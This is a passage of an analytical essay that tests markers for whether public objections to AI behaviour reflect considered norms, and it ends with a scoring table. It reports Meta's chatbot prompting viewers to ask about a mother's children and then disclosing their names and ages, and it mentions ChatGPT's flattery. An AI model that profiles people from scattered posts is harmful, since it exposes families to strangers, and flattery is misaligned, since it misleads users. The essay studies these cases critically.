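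The charge of bias against white people persisted. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in the federal government, which cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. But party loyalty may have sustained the complaint. Some critics presumably believe that a chatbot should treat requests about every race alike, which is a respectable principle and may well be considered. Others may object only when their own side is disadvantaged. We can't tell whether the objection expresses a considered norm without asking the same people about several groups.

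### Meta's questions about children, September 2026

In early September 2026 Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah with a few hundred followers on Instagram, posted a video of herself and her young daughter singing in the car. Under the copy of the video on Facebook, Meta's chatbot suggested that viewers ask, "Who's the child passenger?" Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that when Robins clicked on the question, the chatbot named both of her daughters, then suggested asking their ages, and gave them. It seems to have pieced this together from years of posts, mostly by grandparents and other relatives rather than by Robins.

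Robins's video about the experience attracted more than 5.6 million views, according to a count by The Sun that Tech Times UK's _Are You F***ing Kidding Me?_ (2026) repeats. Watching the video didn't mean agreeing with her, and some viewers presumably thought she had only herself to blame. Meta said the feature was meant to help people learn more about posts and drew only on information the user could already see. It accepted that Robins shouldn't have received those questions and said it had fixed the problem.

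When commenters publicly raised the best argument against Robins, that she had chosen to post her children online, she replied, "You're right. I did." She decided to take down identifiable pictures of them and to ask relatives to do the same. But she kept her objection and made it more precise, saying she had agreed to share a video but not to let an AI assemble a profile of her family. This is what endorsement on reflection should look like, though it is only one person's, and she was still unsure of some facts. She believed that one photograph was a picture she had deleted years earlier, and said she didn't know how it had turned up. The OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the point about deleted photos in an AI-generated summary, but adds no evidence that Meta had kept them.

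A month later, Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026) reported that Robins was still involved in the privacy debate and uncomfortable with the attention. In November, Montana's attorney general was leading an investigation by several states into reports that Meta's agent had profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). The investigation suggests a continuing concern about privacy at Meta, but it shouldn't be counted as the same objection persisting, because exposing a bank balance is a different act from assembling a child's biography out of visible posts.

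The closest earlier principle comes from the 2006 protest against Facebook's News Feed. There, too, the information was already visible, and users objected to the company gathering it in one place. Few of the protesters can have been thinking about chatbots, so they can't have tailored their principle to fit this case.

Concern about children and chatbots in general is a weaker match. US Senator Ed Markey wrote to Meta about its chatbots in September 2023, and again after Reuters revealed internal guidelines on how they could talk to children. Both letters came well before Robins's video, but a principle about what a chatbot may say to a child doesn't cover what it may tell a stranger about one, so a rater who counted this concern as a match would be matching only the topic.

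The objection probably expresses a considered norm, though the evidence depends heavily on one articulate parent, and nobody has asked people who find the feature useful. If so, removing the suggested questions would not be enough, because a chatbot that stopped suggesting "Who's the child passenger?" but still answered a stranger who typed it would violate the same norm.

### What the cases show about the markers

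Persistence was measurable mainly where the company refused to give way. In the other cases, the company changed or withdrew the behavior within days or weeks, so protesters had nothing left to oppose. A developer who ranked protests by how long they lasted would therefore put the campaign for GPT-4o above the objection to Grok's images, although the case that the Grok objection expresses a considered norm is far stronger. The GPT-4o campaign also shows that a wish can last as long as a norm, so persistence alone can't distinguish the two.

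Nobody measured whether people in these cases still endorsed their objections on reflection, and there was almost as little evidence of agreement among people with different stakes. The records do contain agreement across languages, countries and parties, which looks similar but can mislead in two ways. People who speak different languages may share the same stake, as the #keep4o campaigners did. People may also reach the same verdict for different reasons, as Gemini's critics did when they relied on several different principles.

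Earlier principles were the most useful marker, largely because laws and company policies have dates and anyone can look them up. However, they record the views of legislators and companies rather than those of individual protesters.

These cases can't validate the markers. They were included because they became famous, and famous protests are likely to be unusually large, long or well founded. None of them is clearly a passing irritation. The nearest candidate from the same period is the complaint that ChatGPT used people's names too often, but nobody tested that one either. Without clear cases of passing irritation, we can't tell how often irritations show the same markers, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

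The scores in the table are judgments made with hindsight. The record of the #keep4o campaign is consistent with both a critic's view that organizers kept it going and a sympathizer's view that it expressed a standing objection. "Partial" is used where there is evidence about a campaign, a company or a legislature but no data on the individual objectors. A fair test would pick backlashes by a fixed rule, such as every AI complaint that passes a certain number of posts in a week.

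| Objection | Persistence | Reflection | Across stakes | Earlier principles | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Partial | Partial | Probably considered | Moderate |
| Keep GPT-4o | Partial | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Mostly a lasting wish | Low |
| Notice before a model goes | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Partial | Probably considered | Moderate |
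| Choice of any past model | Partial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open | Low |
| Grok's sexualized images, 2026 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Considered | High |
| Gemini's false history, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Partial | Partial | Probably considered | Low to moderate |
| Gemini's alleged bias, 2024 | Partial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Open | Low |
| Meta's questions about children, 2026 | Unknown | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Probably considered | Low to moderate |
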